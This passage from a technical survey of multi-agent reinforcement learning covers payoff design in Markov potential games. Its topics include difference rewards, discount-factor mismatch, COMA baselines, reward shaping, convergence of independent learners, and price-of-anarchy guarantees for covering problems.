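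Checking payoff tables state by state can therefore mislead a designer in both directions. The competitive example also depends on the exact discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would discount the later loss of 1.11 to 0.56, so it would care about winning the round.

### The discount factor has to match too

Leonardos and colleagues use a definition that gives all agents the same γ, and the proof for the team reward requires that γ to equal the designer's. Suppose the agent in the restrain/take example receives the team reward, but its own discount factor is 0.4 while welfare still uses 0.9. Restraint is now worth 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 to the agent, and taking is still worth 2, so the agent takes. It gains 0.33 and welfare falls by 8, even though the agent's reward at each step equals the collective result of that step. In this example, the same happens whenever the agent's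 discount factor is below 0.5.

If all the agents have a discount factor of 0.4, the game is still a Markov potential game, but its potential is welfare discounted at 0.4. That isn't the objective the designer specified, and learners that increase it would reliably destroy the good state.

If agents have different discount factors, there may be no exact potential of any kind. Suppose two agents each choose whether to act, and one unit of welfare arrives a step later if both do. Both receive the team reward, but their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.4. Starting with neither acting, the patient agent starts acting, then the impatient one does, then the patient one stops, and then the impatient one stops. The gains to the agent that switches are 0, 0.4, −0.9 and 0, which add up to −0.5. With an exact potential they would add up to zero, because the agents end where they started.

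The designer can correct for a known difference in discount factors by multiplying the payment at step t by (γ/γᵢ)ᵗ, where γᵢ is the agent's own discount factor. In the restrain/take example, the multiplier is 2.25ᵗ, and the agent's discounted total again equals W. The correction is hard to use in practice because by step 10 the payment is already more than 3,300 times the welfare it represents.

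### When step-by-step payoffs are enough

Step-by-step difference rewards work if no agent's action affects the transitions, though the next state may still depend on the current one. Suppose the radio pairs from the previous section choose channels while background noise rises and falls by itself. A pair's choice affects interference now but not the noise later. The sum of the subtracted terms then depends only on chance and on the others' policies, as the characterisation requires, so comparing single steps gives the same incentives as comparing whole futures. Leonardos and colleagues prove more generally that, under the same condition, any potentials for the separate states combine into a potential for the game.

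They also give a broader condition that allows actions to affect transitions. It requires that the expected discounted sum of an agent's extra terms not depend on that agent's own policy. This comes close to restating what the designer wants to prove, but it is useful when the extra term is the same constant in every state, because the total is then the same along every path. In the restrain/take example, subtracting 1 at every step in both states would leave the incentive unchanged, while subtracting it only in the good state reverses the incentive.

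Many physical systems satisfy a different condition, that each agent has its own state, such as a robot's position, which changes only with that agent's own state and action. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games of this kind. Payoffs may depend on everyone's states and actions, but each agent's policy uses only its own state. The agents' paths are then independent of one another, and one agent's deviation does not affect the others' paths.

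Their running example is a covering game on a grid. Some squares hold treasure, each robot covers the squares around it, and welfare at each step is the total value of the treasure that at least one robot covers. The difference reward with absence as the default gives a robot the value of the treasure that it alone covers. This equals welfare minus the value of what the other robots cover, which the robot's own moves never change, so welfare is an exact potential over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but the same argument applies to a discounted sum because it holds for each step separately.

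This condition on payoffs is stricter than requiring a potential in each state. The potential at each step has to match the agent's payoff when either its state or its action changes, because a deviation also changes the agent's state. Difference rewards that compare welfare with and without the agent meet this condition, since removing the agent removes both its state and its action.

The restriction on policies matters as much as the restriction on movement. Suppose two robots both cover a treasure worth 5, and the second robot's policy is to follow the first. If the first robot moves to an empty corner, the second follows, and welfare falls from 5 to 0. The first robot's step-by-step difference reward is 5 − 5 = 0 before the move and 0 − 0 = 0 after it, so its payoff does not reflect the loss. Zhang and colleagues call the restriction to local policies a major limitation of their setting,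 since real robots often respond to their neighbours.

Traffic fits the same pattern if drivers don't react to one another on the way. *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes travellers moving through a road network to their own destinations. At every step before arrival, a traveller incurs a small time cost and, if moving, a congestion cost equal to the number of travellers on the chosen road. Each traveller's location depends only on their own moves. Like the congestion games in the background section, this game has a potential that differs from total cost.

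A designer could make welfare the potential here by changing each traveller's charge to the congestion cost they add. With N travellers on a road, the total congestion cost is N², and removing one of them lowers it by 2N − 1. Each of three travellers would then be charged 5 instead of 3, where the extra 2 is the delay that the traveller causes to the others.

Zhou and colleagues also relax the requirement that all agents share one potential. Each agent has a local potential that only has to match payoff changes for agents within a certain distance in the network. This is enough for their learning results, but local potentials don't by themselves give the designer one collective objective that every agent raises.

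In many systems, each agent does affect the shared state, but only slightly. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, measures how much one agent can shift the transition probabilities by changing its action, and includes this as a separate error term in a bound on learning.

### Comparing whole futures without rerunning the system

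In other cases, the designer has to compare whole futures. Wolpert and Lawson's shortcut for avoiding reruns applies when the agents choose only at the start of an episode and a fixed rule then determines how the whole system evolves. It works because of a property of linear rules.

Let x be the vector of the agents' starting actions. If every step is linear, the whole history equals Cx for some matrix C. Column i of C gives what one unit of agent i's action adds to each part of the history. The designer can find the history with agent i's action set to zero by subtracting xᵢ times column i from the actual history.

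For example, suppose two agents' actions x₁ and x₂ lead to a final state with components 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. If both actions are 1, the final state is (3, 4). The first agent's column is (2, 1), and subtracting it leaves (1, 3), the same state that a rerun with x₁ = 0 would produce. If welfare is the product of the two components, it is 12 with the first agent's action and 3 without it, so the difference reward is 9. Only the dynamics have to be linear, since the designer can apply any welfare function to the adjusted state.

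The match with welfare is exact because the baseline is the welfare of a whole counterfactual future. However, the designer needs to know column i, which requires a model of how agent i's action spreads through the system. The method also covers only agents that make their learned choices at the start, so it excludes policies that respond to each new state.

Wolpert and Lawson extend the idea to quadratic rules by treating each product of two agents' values as a separate variable. The rule is then linear in the longer list of variables, but the designer has to subtract as many terms as there are agents, because each agent appears in that many products. For arbitrary rules, the list can grow exponentially. They therefore also propose giving up an exact baseline and approximating the counterfactual with a Taylor series, which uses the derivatives of the dynamics to estimate the effect of a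 small change in the agent's action.

A test of the linear method used 50 learning agents and a welfare function made of randomly weighted interactions between pairs. The difference reward clearly outperformed the team reward, even when the agents could observe only a quarter of the final state and the team-reward learners had the full value of welfare.

With three quarters of the state observable, they compared two versions of the payoff. The first subtracted a partly observed baseline from the true welfare, which keeps the system factored. The second used partial observations in both terms, which lowered factoredness to about 90%. The second version consistently did better because its payoffs were less noisy. An exact potential guarantees that any action that raises an agent's payoff also raises welfare, but the agent still has to detect which actions raise its payoff, and noise makes that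 harder.

### Why the same subtraction is harmless inside a learning rule

A designer who controls the learning algorithm can reduce noise without changing the payoffs. In policy gradient methods, an agent tries an action, estimates the total discounted payoff that follows, and raises or lowers the probability of that action accordingly. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, a method that uses the counterfactual comparison in this last step.

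Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted welfare if the agents take the joint action a in state s and then follow their current policies. During training, a central "critic" learns to estimate Q. Agent i's update uses the quantity

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | s) Q(s, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the actions aᵢ′ that agent i could have taken. The subtracted term is the agent's average result with the others' current actions held fixed. It resembles the aristocrat utility, but it averages over long-run welfare instead of welfare at one step.

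The baseline has no effect on the average update. Call it b. The update for an action is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, so the baseline's average contribution is −b times

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The argument works for any baseline that doesn't depend on agent i's own action, a rule that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states in general form.

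The restrain/take example shows how this differs from changing the reward. Suppose the agent currently restrains half the time. Under the team reward, restraining now and following the current policy afterwards is worth 3.45, and taking is worth 2. COMA's baseline is their average, 2.73. Subtracting it gives restraint a weight of +0.73 and taking a weight of −0.73, so the agent raises its probability of restraining.

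If the learner's update subtracts from both values the 1 that the default would have yielded at this step, they become 2.45 and 1, and the gap of 1.45 in favour of restraint is unchanged. But if the designer subtracts that 1 from the reward whenever the system is in the good state, restraint is worth 0.82 and taking is worth 1, so the agent learns to take. The update subtracts the 1 only once, after the learner has added up the future rewards, whereas the changed reward subtracts it again at every later visit to the good state, and the action affects those visits.

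COMA's baseline changes as the agent learns, like the baseline of the aristocrat utility, but its average contribution to each update is zero under the agent's current policy. The payoff is still the team reward, so discounted welfare remains the potential. COMA needs no default action or extra simulation, but it does need an accurate critic, because errors in Q can still push the agent in the wrong direction.

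*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the approach, treating COMA as the standard example. It adapts COMA's baseline with a predictor that averages over teammates' behaviour instead of using the actions they took.

### The "potential" in reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has another well-known use of the word "potential". In potential-based reward shaping, the designer chooses a function Ψ of the state and adds

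γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

to the reward whenever the system moves from s to s′. The usual purpose is to speed up learning, for example by making Ψ higher in states closer to a goal. Ψ assigns a number to each state, whereas the potential Φ of a Markov potential game depends on everybody's policies and has to match the agents' incentives.

The added rewards cancel over time. The first step adds γΨ(s₁), and the second step, after discounting, subtracts it. If play continues forever and Ψ is bounded, the total is −Ψ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. In an episode that ends after T steps, the total also includes γᵀΨ(s_T), so the designer should set Ψ to zero in every final state.

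As Garrido-Merchán reports, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that no other form of additive shaping preserves a single agent's optimal policies in every environment. In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to games. Each agent can have its own Ψᵢ without changing the set of Nash equilibria, though learners may end up at a different equilibrium.

This follows from the characterisation at the start of the section, because agent i's policy cannot affect the term −Ψᵢ(s₀). If discounted welfare was an exact potential before shaping, it remains one afterwards. For the same reason, shaping cannot make welfare the potential of a game with selfish payoffs. Shaping also preserves every equilibrium of the original game, including the bad ones.

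Shaping can still make the right choice much easier to learn. In the restrain/take example, let Ψ be the best welfare achievable from each state, which is 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The shaped reward is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for restraint and 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 for taking. The difference of 8 is the same as in the comparison of whole futures, and it now appears in a single step, so even the agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would restrain. But to build this Ψ, the designer must already know the best achievable welfare from every state, which usually means having solved the problem the agents were meant to solve by learning.

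## Proofs about learning: where independent learners end up

If discounted welfare is an exact potential, agents that each follow the gradient of their own payoff jointly perform gradient ascent on welfare, as a single optimiser controlling all their policies would. Leonardos and colleagues prove that this process reaches an ε-equilibrium after a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². That equilibrium may have much lower welfare than the best one.

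### Separate gradients add up to one climb

Suppose each agent's policy is a table of probabilities. The gradient of Vᵢ with respect to agent i's own table measures how slightly raising each probability would change the agent's long-run payoff. At every iteration, all the agents simultaneously move their tables a small step along their own gradients. If a step leaves an agent with an invalid set of probabilities, the agent takes the nearest valid one.

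In a Markov potential game, Vᵢ = Φ + Uᵢ, and Uᵢ doesn't depend on agent i's policy. Vᵢ and Φ therefore have the same gradient with respect to agent i's own probabilities. Each agent computes one block of the gradient of Φ, and together the blocks form the whole gradient. The correction to valid probabilities also works separately for each agent. The simultaneous updates are thus exactly one step of gradient ascent on Φ, though no agent needs to know Φ.

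Small steps avoid the endless alternation between (0,0) and (1,1) in the two-agent game from the background section. If the first agent picks 1 with probability x and the second with probability y, the average potential is

Φ = 3x + 2y − 6xy.

The first agent's gradient is 3 − 6y and the second's is 2 − 6x. From x = y = 0, a step size of 0.1 takes them to (0.3, 0.2) and then (0.48, 0.22). The second agent's gradient is now negative, so it starts lowering y, and by the fifth step they are at (1, 0), where Φ has its maximum of 3. With a step size of 0.5, both overshoot to (1, 1) and alternate as before.

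Leonardos and colleagues prove that with a step size of (1−γ)³/(2nγA), where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions any agent has, every step raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance moved. For two agents with two actions each and γ = 0.9, this step size is about 0.00014. Because Φ has an upper limit, the agents cannot keep making large moves and must eventually reach policies where Φ is almost flat.

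A flat point is an equilibrium because, with the other agents' policies fixed, if agent i can't improve its policy with a small change, that policy is already its best. This requires the starting distribution to cover every state, since an agent gets no gradient in a state it never visits.

The bound on the number of steps is proportional to the number of agents, the number of states and 1/ε². It also grows as 1/(1−γ)⁵, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the bound by more than 30. The theorem guarantees that the agents reach an ε-equilibrium at some step, but not that they will be at an equilibrium when training stops.

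### Bigger problems and noisier learners

The gradient weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, which makes learning slow in rarely visited states. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) drop this weight and update each state directly from the agent's expected long-run payoff for each action. They still need about 1/ε² iterations with exact values, but their bound doesn't explicitly contain the number of states. The bound is on the most any agent could gain by deviating, averaged over all iterations. If this average is ε, the policies from at least one iteration form an ε-equilibrium, but to find that iteration the designer would have to compute every agent's best response at each one.

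Real learners have to estimate these quantities from sampled runs. Leonardos and colleagues end each run with probability 1 − γ at every step, so that the undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum on average. The estimates become extremely noisy when some actions are rare, so each agent must also act at random a small fraction of the time. This raises the bound to about 1/ε⁶ iterations. Ding and colleagues use linear function approximation, in which an agent estimates payoffs as a weighted sum of features instead of storing a value for every state. They need about 1/ε⁵ samples, so halving ε requires 32 times as many.

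Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, point out that these gradient methods need either a simulator or communication between agents. They propose a method in which each agent sees only the state and its own actions and payoffs. Each agent updates its payoff estimates quickly and its policy slowly, so that the estimates can keep up with the other agents' changes. The potential then rises whenever the agents are outside a set of ε-equilibria, where ε depends partly on how much they explore. However, the potential is only guaranteed to be at least as high in the long run as at the worst ε-equilibrium. Convergence to an ε-equilibrium needs further assumptions, and there is no bound on how long it takes.

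Most practical systems use a softmax policy instead of storing probabilities directly. The policy gives each action a score and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, show that softmax policies create flat points that aren't equilibria. The gradient for an action's score contains the action's current probability as a factor, so a learner barely reinforces a good action that it almost never takes.

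In the prisoner's dilemma with the team reward, cooperating against a defector raises an agent's payoff by 3. The gradient for the agent's cooperation score is 0.75 if it cooperates half the time, but only 0.03 if it cooperates 1% of the time. When both agents always defect, both gradients are zero, even though either agent would gain 3 by cooperating.

Zhang and colleagues still obtain a rate of about 1/ε², but the bound is divided by the square of the lowest probability that an agent gives to its best action during training, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Penalizing very small probabilities removes this factor but makes the bound grow faster with the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every policy visits every state. In the restrain/take example in the previous section, this holds only if some runs start in the bad state, because an agent that always restrains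 would otherwise never reach it.

### The starting point decides which equilibrium

Suppose the potential values in the two-agent game above, 0, 2, 3 and −1, are also the welfare values, and the designer gives both agents that welfare as their reward. If the same learners start from x = 0.1 and y = 0.6 with the same step size, they end at the equilibrium (0, 1), where welfare is 2, rather than at the one where welfare is 3.

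In their work on softmax learners, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the Nash gap, the most any agent could gain by deviating, from the optimality gap, the amount by which welfare falls short of its maximum. With a single agent, a Nash gap of 0 implies an optimality gap of 0. In a team it does not, and at (0, 1) the Nash gap is 0 while the optimality gap is 1. The convergence theorems bound only the Nash gap, and the next section shows that the optimality gap can be of any size.

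The remaining flat point, at x = 1/3 and y = 1/2, is the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, and welfare there averages 1. It is a saddle point, so learners that start exactly there stay, but a slight push can send them uphill towards one of the other two. Tatarenko (2018), in *Stochastic Learning in Potential Games*, uses deliberate noise to provide this push in one-shot games where actions are continuous quantities. She proves that the agents reach a local maximum of the potential even if each sees only its own actions and payoffs, though that maximum can be far below the global one.

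### When the environment reacts to the policies

All these results assume that payoffs and transition probabilities stay fixed during learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies "performative" games, in which the environment changes in response to the policies the agents deploy, as when a new traffic-routing policy changes congestion patterns.

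In this setting, each environment may have its own potential. A learning step raises the potential that applied when the agents took the step, but the environment then changes in response, and the new potential may be lower for the same policies. Mandal assumes that the potential shifts by at most ε_L times the size of the policy change. Independent gradient ascent then reaches a point where no agent can gain much by deviating. However long the agents train, though, the bound on that gain doesn't fall below a floor that is proportional to ε_L and grows with the square root of the number of agents. If ε_L is zero, the floor disappears and the usual 1/ε² rate applies.

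The guarantee is for a mixture, in which the agents pick one of their past sets of policies at random and all use it. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues had already proved in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) that the best iterate converges in this setting and that, for some algorithms, the last iterate also converges in the limit.

Mandal also shows that without a potential, agents can still always reach a weaker "local" stability, which tests deviations using the states that the current policies visit. This test can miss large gains from deviating. In one of his examples, a player must survive a chain of stages, and at each stage a second player determines which of the first player's two actions is safe. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action is fatal half the time. The second player tosses a coin once to choose which action is safe at every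 stage, and the first player picks at random at each stage.

The first player survives each stage with probability 0.75, and all ten with probability 0.06. Changing its policy at a single stage doesn't help, because each action is equally likely to be the safe one. But if it always picked the same action, it would survive all ten about half the time. The policies are therefore locally stable, even though the first player could do nearly nine times better. In a performative potential game, the guarantee for gradient learners also covers whole-policy changes like this one, up to the floor.

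Even Mandal's definition of full stability evaluates a deviation in the current environment, without accounting for how the environment would react to the deviating agent's new policy. Learners can therefore settle on stable policies when other policies would have produced an environment with higher welfare.

### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning can leave a poor equilibrium because agents sometimes choose worse actions. In a one-shot game played repeatedly, one randomly chosen agent revises its action in each round while the others repeat theirs. The revising agent i picks action aᵢ with probability

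exp(β uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(β uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of its actions. If β is 0, it chooses completely at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks its best action. The noise vanishes as β grows.

With an exact potential, the long-run probability of a joint action a is proportional to exp(βΦ(a)). When agent i revises, the odds of one action over another are exp(β times the difference in i's payoff), and that difference equals the difference in Φ. So if joint actions occur in proportion to exp(βΦ), moves between any two are equally frequent in both directions, and the proportions stay the same. Any term dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) added to agent i's payoff cancels from the odds, so team rewards and difference rewards lead to the same long-run behaviour. An ordinal potential wouldn't be enough, because the odds depend on the size of each change.

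In the two-agent game with welfare values 0, 2, 3 and −1, the agents spend 70% of the time at the best joint action if β = 1, 95% if β = 3 and 99.3% if β = 5. In each case, they spend most of their time there whichever joint action they start from.

Getting from (0, 1) to (1, 0) by single moves can take a long time, because one agent first has to accept a loss. The easier route is for the second agent to switch to 0, which lowers welfare by 2. This happens about once in 800 rounds at β = 3 and about once in 44,000 at β = 5. Raising β reduces the noise, so the agents stay longer at the best outcome but also take longer to find it.

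Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first general bound on this time. They prove that the expected potential comes within ε of its maximum after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of agents. The bound grows as a power of the number of joint actions. If each agent has four actions, 10 agents have about a million joint actions and 20 have about a trillion. The exponent is larger when the potential's second-highest value is close to its highest.

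Without further assumptions, the time must grow exponentially with the number of agents, because finding a near-maximum of an arbitrary potential is computationally hard. If the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters, the time grows only polynomially.

A revising agent also needs to know what payoff each of its actions would have given against the other agents' current actions. Maddux and colleagues prove similar bounds for a variant that compares only two actions per round, and for agents whose payoff observations contain small errors.

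### Reaching the best policies in a game with states

In a Markov game, an action's long-run payoff depends on what everyone will do later, so it changes as the others learn. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, treat each state as a separate one-shot game whose payoffs are the agents' current estimates of immediate plus discounted future payoff. The agents play these games using log-linear learning and update the estimates more and more slowly, which gives play in each state time to settle. When all agents receive the same reward, they end up close to the highest achievable discounted welfare, with an error that depends on the noise remaining in their choices. However, each agent must observe the others' actions.

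*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) removes that requirement. Its algorithm runs on two timescales. During each long phase, every agent keeps its main policy fixed, apart from a little random experimentation, and uses Q-learning to estimate the long-run payoff of each action in each state. The estimates are reliable because no agent changes its main policy during a phase.

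At the end of the phase, each agent compares its policy's score with its best score from recent phases. If the score is about as good, the agent is satisfied and rarely tries a random new policy; otherwise it tries one much more often. The agents therefore leave poor joint policies faster than good ones. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, with long enough phases and rare enough experiments by satisfied agents, the probability that the agents are using a team-optimal policy eventually stays above 1 − ε for any chosen ε.

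This is close to random search, and the proof gives a sense of how slow it could be. For an idealised version, they bound the fraction of time spent away from the optimum by

g / (g + p),

where g is the sum of the satisfied agents' experiment rates and p is the chance that all the dissatisfied agents jump to one particular joint policy at once. Suppose each agent has two actions in each of two states, which gives it four policies without randomness, and experiments half the time when dissatisfied. For two agents, p is (1/8)², and the bound falls to 5% if each satisfied agent experiments about once in 2,400 phases. For ten agents, p is (1/8)¹⁰, and the same guarantee requires about one experiment in 200 billion phases.

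The algorithm also depends on levels of payoff, whereas gradient and log-linear learners respond only to differences. The theorem requires one set of joint policies to be the best for every agent, which is always true of the team reward but can fail for a difference reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with defection as the default, an agent gets 1 if both cooperate but 3 if it cooperates and the other agent defects. An agent that has once received 3 would be dissatisfied with mutual cooperation, even though that is the best outcome. The theorem also requires that the agents can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage such as the bad state in the restrain/take example.

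### Learnability: why the difference reward can still win

With exact gradients, learners follow the same path whether they are trained on the team reward or on the difference between whole futures. The paths differ when agents learn from noisy experience. Wolpert and Tumer preferred the difference reward for its "learnability", meaning how strongly an agent's payoff responds to its own action compared with everyone else's.

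Suppose welfare is a sum of n independent contributions, one from each agent, and each contribution varies between trials with variance σ². An agent with the team reward wants to compare two actions whose effects on welfare differ by 1. In every trial, the other n − 1 agents add noise with variance (n − 1)σ² to its payoff. After m trials of each action, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

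√(2(n − 1)σ²/m).

For n = 101 and σ = 1, the agent needs 800 trials of each action to bring this down to 0.5, half the size of the effect. With 1,001 agents it would need 8,000. The difference reward subtracts the others' contributions, which are the same whether the agent takes its action or the default, so all of this noise disappears. If the agent's own contribution has no other source of noise, one trial of each action is enough.

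In Wolpert and Lawson's account, high welfare requires that agents do well by their own payoffs, that doing well by those payoffs also means doing well by welfare, and that the resulting joint actions are good overall. Learnability concerns the first requirement and factoredness the second. A difference reward improves on the team reward only on the first requirement, so it doesn't remove poor equilibria.

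A payoff's "opacity" measures how hard it is for an agent to learn from, by comparing the payoff's sensitivity to the other agents' actions with its sensitivity to the agent's own. Factored payoffs usually can't have zero opacity for every agent, because agents' effects on welfare interact. Among payoffs that subtract from collective welfare a term independent of the agent's own action, the aristocrat utility approximately minimises expected opacity.

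The prisoner's dilemma shows the same ordering. Suppose the other agent cooperates half the time, and an agent cooperates in one round and defects in another. Cooperating is better by 2 on average under all three payoffs. The variance of the difference between the two observed payoffs is 2.5 with the team reward, 1 with the difference reward under either default, and 0.5 with the aristocrat utility when its baseline weights both actions equally.

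## Worst-case results: how much welfare an equilibrium can lose

Making welfare an exact potential doesn't limit how much welfare an equilibrium can lose. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and welfare is 100 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. Each agent's payoff equals welfare. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Its welfare is 1% of the maximum, and replacing 100 with a larger number makes that fraction as small as we like. Any guarantee therefore requires assumptions about the structure of the welfare function.

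### Smoothness

Most guarantees of this kind use a condition called smoothness, which Tim Roughgarden introduced. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* gives a generalised version that suits designed payoffs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ > 0 and μ > −1, if every two joint actions a and a* satisfy

Σᵢ [uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] + W(a) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a).

Each term in the sum is what agent i would gain by switching alone from its part in a to its part in a*. The condition therefore requires that when a* is much better than a, the agents' gains from switching alone add up to a substantial amount. The game above fails this requirement because each agent would lose 1 by moving alone from 0 to 1, even though moving together would raise welfare by 99.

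Now let a be an equilibrium and a* the best joint action. No agent gains by deviating from a, so the sum is at most zero. This leaves W(a) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a), and therefore

W(a) / W(a*) ≥ λ / (1 + μ).

In an ε-equilibrium with n agents, the sum is at most nε, which lowers the guaranteed welfare by nε/(1 + μ).

Roughgarden's original condition also required the payoffs to add up to no more than welfare. The team reward breaks this rule because it gives each of the n learners the full welfare. The generalised version uses only gains from deviations, so any term dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) that depends only on the other learners' actions cancels, and team and difference rewards have the same λ and μ.

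The bound also covers agents that never settle into an equilibrium, provided they have no regret. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, its average payoff is at least what it would have earned by playing any one fixed action against the same moves by the others. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee this. The proof extends by applying the inequality in every round, with that round's joint action as a, and averaging over rounds. The average of the sum is the agents' total regret per round for not having played their parts of a*, which cannot stay above zero. Long-run average welfare is therefore at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best achievable.

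That argument applies to a one-shot game played repeatedly, but not to a Markov game, where the other agents' recorded moves may depend on what the agent did.

### Covering problems

In a covering problem, each agent picks items from its own options, and welfare is the total value of the items that at least one agent covers. The difference reward, with absence as the default, gives an agent the value of the items that it alone covers, so the rewards in a add up to at most W(a). An agent that switches alone to its part in a* receives at least the value of the items in that part that nobody covers in a. Summed over all agents, the rewards from these separate switches are at least W(a*) − W(a). The inequality therefore holds with λ = μ = 1, so every equilibrium has at least half the best possible welfare.

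A two-agent example shows that the guarantee can't be higher. Agent 1 can cover A or B, worth 1 each, and agent 2 can cover A or nothing. Under the team reward, there is an equilibrium with welfare 1 in which agent 1 covers A and agent 2 covers nothing. Welfare would stay at 1 if only agent 2 switched to A or only agent 1 switched to B. The maximum welfare is 2, reached when agent 1 covers B and agent 2 covers A.

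The designer can remove this equilibrium by rewarding agents for covering the same item. Suppose an agent receives the full value of an item it covers alone, but two agents covering the same item each receive 0.418 of its value. Agent 2 now gains 0.418 by joining A. Agent 1's payoff then falls to 0.418, so it moves to B, where it gets 1.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoffs under the sharing rule | Potential of the sharing rule | Welfare |
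|---|---|---|---|
| A, idle | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, idle | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A | 0.418, 0.418 | 1.418 | 1 |
| B, A | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The potential of this rule rises when agent 2 joins A, although welfare doesn't. That mismatch lets the agents escape.

Martin Gairing proposed the rule in 2009. When j agents choose the same item, each receives a fraction f(j) of the item's value. The fractions for one to four agents are 1, 0.418, 0.254 and 0.180. Covering games under such a rule are smooth with λ = 1 and with μ equal to the largest difference j·f(j) − f(j+1) over all j. Under the difference reward, f(2) is 0, so μ is 1. Raising f(2) lowers the difference for j = 1 but raises it for j = 2, because it also rewards agents for staying on a crowded item. Gairing's fractions make the difference the same for every j, at 1/(e − 1), or about 0.582. Every equilibrium then has at least 1/1.582 of the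 best welfare, which is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Splitting each item's value equally doesn't achieve this. With f(j) = 1/j, μ approaches 1 as more agents can share an item, so the guarantee falls towards a half. Gairing's rule isn't budget-balanced, since two agents on an item receive only 0.836 of its value between them. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) point out in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that when all agents have the same options, no centralised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

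The comparison extends beyond covering to problems where each additional agent using a resource adds no more welfare than the one before. The curvature c of the welfare function is 0 if every agent adds as much as the first, and 1 if the added welfare eventually shrinks to nothing, as in covering. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) proves that a payoff rule using only local information can guarantee a fraction 1 − c/e of the optimal welfare. The team reward guarantees 1/(1 + c). At c = 0.5, these are 82% and 67%.

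### The case for optimising the worst equilibrium

These results support choosing the payoffs whose worst equilibrium is best, rather than payoffs that match welfare. Paccagnan, Chandan, Marden and colleagues have developed this approach in a series of papers. They argue mainly that the designer usually cannot predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the formal terms of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), the price of anarchy is the approximation guarantee of any algorithm that finds an equilibrium. A designer may also have to fix the payoff rule before knowing how many agents there will be, what options they will have or what the items will be worth.

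*When Smoothness is Not Enough* compares the two principles on 100,000 random welfare functions to find out how much this could matter outside covering problems. For each function, the researchers drew ten numbers between 0 and 1 and sorted them from largest to smallest. The largest was the welfare added by the first agent on a resource, the next was that added by the second agent, and so on. They used linear programs to compute the exact price of anarchy under the team reward and under the best local rule. The best rule improved the guarantee by a factor of about 1.144 on average, enough to turn a guarantee of 70% into one of 80%.

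The improvement is in the guarantee for the worst possible game with each welfare function, and the comparison involved no learning. The optimised rule's guarantee couldn't be worse than the team reward's, because the local rules searched include the difference reward, which has the same equilibria as the team reward.

### What the better guarantee costs

When welfare is the potential, the best joint action is always an equilibrium, but under Gairing's rule it may not be. Suppose agent 1 can cover only A, worth 1, while agent 2 can cover A or C, and C is worth 0.4. The best outcome covers both items and gives welfare 1.4. But under Gairing's rule agent 2 receives 0.4 on C and 0.418 on A, so it joins agent 1 on A and welfare is 1. This is the only equilibrium. Under the difference reward, agent 2 would receive 0.4 on C and nothing on A, so the agents would reach the best outcome from any starting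 point.

The loss grows with the number of agents. If three other agents join agent 1, and each could instead take a separate item worth 0.17, all four choose A and welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.51. In the limit, even the best equilibrium may reach only 63% of the maximum welfare.

Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that local rules of this kind must trade off the welfare they guarantee at the worst equilibrium against the welfare they guarantee at the best one. They measure the latter with the price of stability, which is welfare at the best equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare. A rule that guarantees 55% at the worst equilibrium can guarantee at most about 85% at the best. A rule that guarantees 60% at the worst can guarantee at most 75% at the best, and at 63% the two guarantees are equal. The difference reward guarantees 50% at the worst equilibrium, but it is the only such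 rule that always keeps the optimum as an equilibrium. It is therefore the better choice when the learning rule selects the equilibrium with the highest potential, as log-linear learning eventually does.

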